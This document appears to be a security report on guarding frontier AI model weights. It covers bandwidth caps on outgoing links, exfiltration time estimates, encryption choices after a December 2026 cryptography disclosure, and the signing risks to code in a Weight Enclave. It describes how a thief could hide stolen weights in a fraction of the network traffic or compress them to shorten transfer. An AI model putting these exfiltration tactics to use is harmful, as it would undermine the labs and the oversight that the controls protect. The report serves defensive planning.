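If each person receives 50 tokens a second, a link of 100 kilobits per second can serve about 55 people at once. That could be enough for a small team sharing a model, but a large lab would need a faster link or several of them. If the lab opened ten such links, a thief who controlled all ten could steal a terabyte in three months. A company should therefore set one limit for the whole site rather than one for each link.

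The times in the table assume that the thief uses the entire link, which would block responses to users, and someone would notice. A careful thief might hide the weights in a tenth of the traffic, which would take ten times as long.

Thieves can also shrink the file. Engineers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the size to a quarter and usually reduces quality only slightly. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy of this kind. At 100 kilobits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about five years to send in full but only 15 months compressed. A lab should calculate its limit from the smallest copy that would still be useful to a rival.

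A software rule is a weak way to enforce the speed limit on data transfers, because an attacker who gains control of the network can change it. Hardware that cannot exceed the limit is safer. But anyone who can enter the room can plug in a faster cable beside it, so this network measure also depends on a locked door, cable inspections and a second person in the room.

Bandwidth limits appear much cheaper than SCIF construction. Suppose the one-gigawatt site has 20 outgoing links and spends $100,000 per link on limiting hardware. It also employs ten engineers for two years, at $400,000 a year each, to rebuild its internal tools around the limits, which brings the total to $10 million. Building the site's computer halls at SCIF prices would cost $500 million to $1 billion, or 50 to 100 times as much. The hardware and engineering prices are assumptions, but the limits would still be much cheaper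 if those prices were several times higher.

The larger drawback of bandwidth limits is that public services and interpretability research need to send out far more data than a limited link can carry. The limits make a lab's weights much safer, but they don't protect small secrets such as keys and research notes. A lab should install the limits before it pays for SCIF-grade walls.

### Encrypted links after the December 2026 disclosure

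*Security Architecture Overview* requires the paired encryption devices that link distant sites to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a federal test of encryption equipment. The test checks that a device uses approved methods correctly and resists tampering, but it cannot reveal an unknown flaw in the mathematics of an approved method.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards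 by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency wants operators to list every public-key algorithm they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Public-key algorithms let two computers agree on a secret key over a line others can read, or prove who signed a message.

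Outside experts, relying on a few lines of public text, disagree about which algorithms are insecure. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that elliptic-curve methods with 256-bit keys, which are common on the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA had recommended larger keys before the discovery. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure.

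The disclosure exposes a weakness in buying the two devices from different suppliers. If both devices agree on their keys with the same mathematical method, a single discovery could defeat them both. The next version of the SL5 Standard should require different methods as well as different suppliers.

One device could use ML-KEM, the NIST post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. The other could use secret keys delivered by courier, which avoids public-key methods. Courier delivery is impractical for a website with millions of visitors but easy for a company with a few sites, since five sites need only ten keys, one for each pair.

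Using ML-KEM in both devices would be riskier. According to Otto, Anthropic released separate research in the same week that slightly weakens the mathematical case for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, the matching standard for signatures. Anthropic said the result does not lead to a practical attack, but that the company is now somewhat less confident in both standards over the long run. According to the joint statement, the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that work.

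*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a spy recorded a full copy of a company's weights as it moved between data centers, new encryption cannot protect that recording. The recording loses value faster than stolen intelligence files do, since a model may be far behind the frontier in two years, while a source's name can stay sensitive for decades. A lab can still reduce the danger by moving full copies of its newest models only on encrypted drives until it has replaced the encryption on its network links.

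Securing signatures may be more urgent than securing the links. An attacker who could forge signatures could pass off malicious code as genuine in a Weight Enclave, but would still have to deliver it to the isolated network. A lab should therefore include its code-signing system and chips when it lists the algorithms it uses. The lab may be able to update the signing system quickly, but it might have to replace a chip that has an old algorithm built into its hardware.

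Physical protection becomes somewhat more valuable when encryption is in doubt, because a spy who cannot reach a cable cannot record its traffic, however weak the encryption is. Running cables through alarmed pipes is practical within one campus but not between distant cities, which is a reason to put the sites that exchange the most sensitive data on the same campus.
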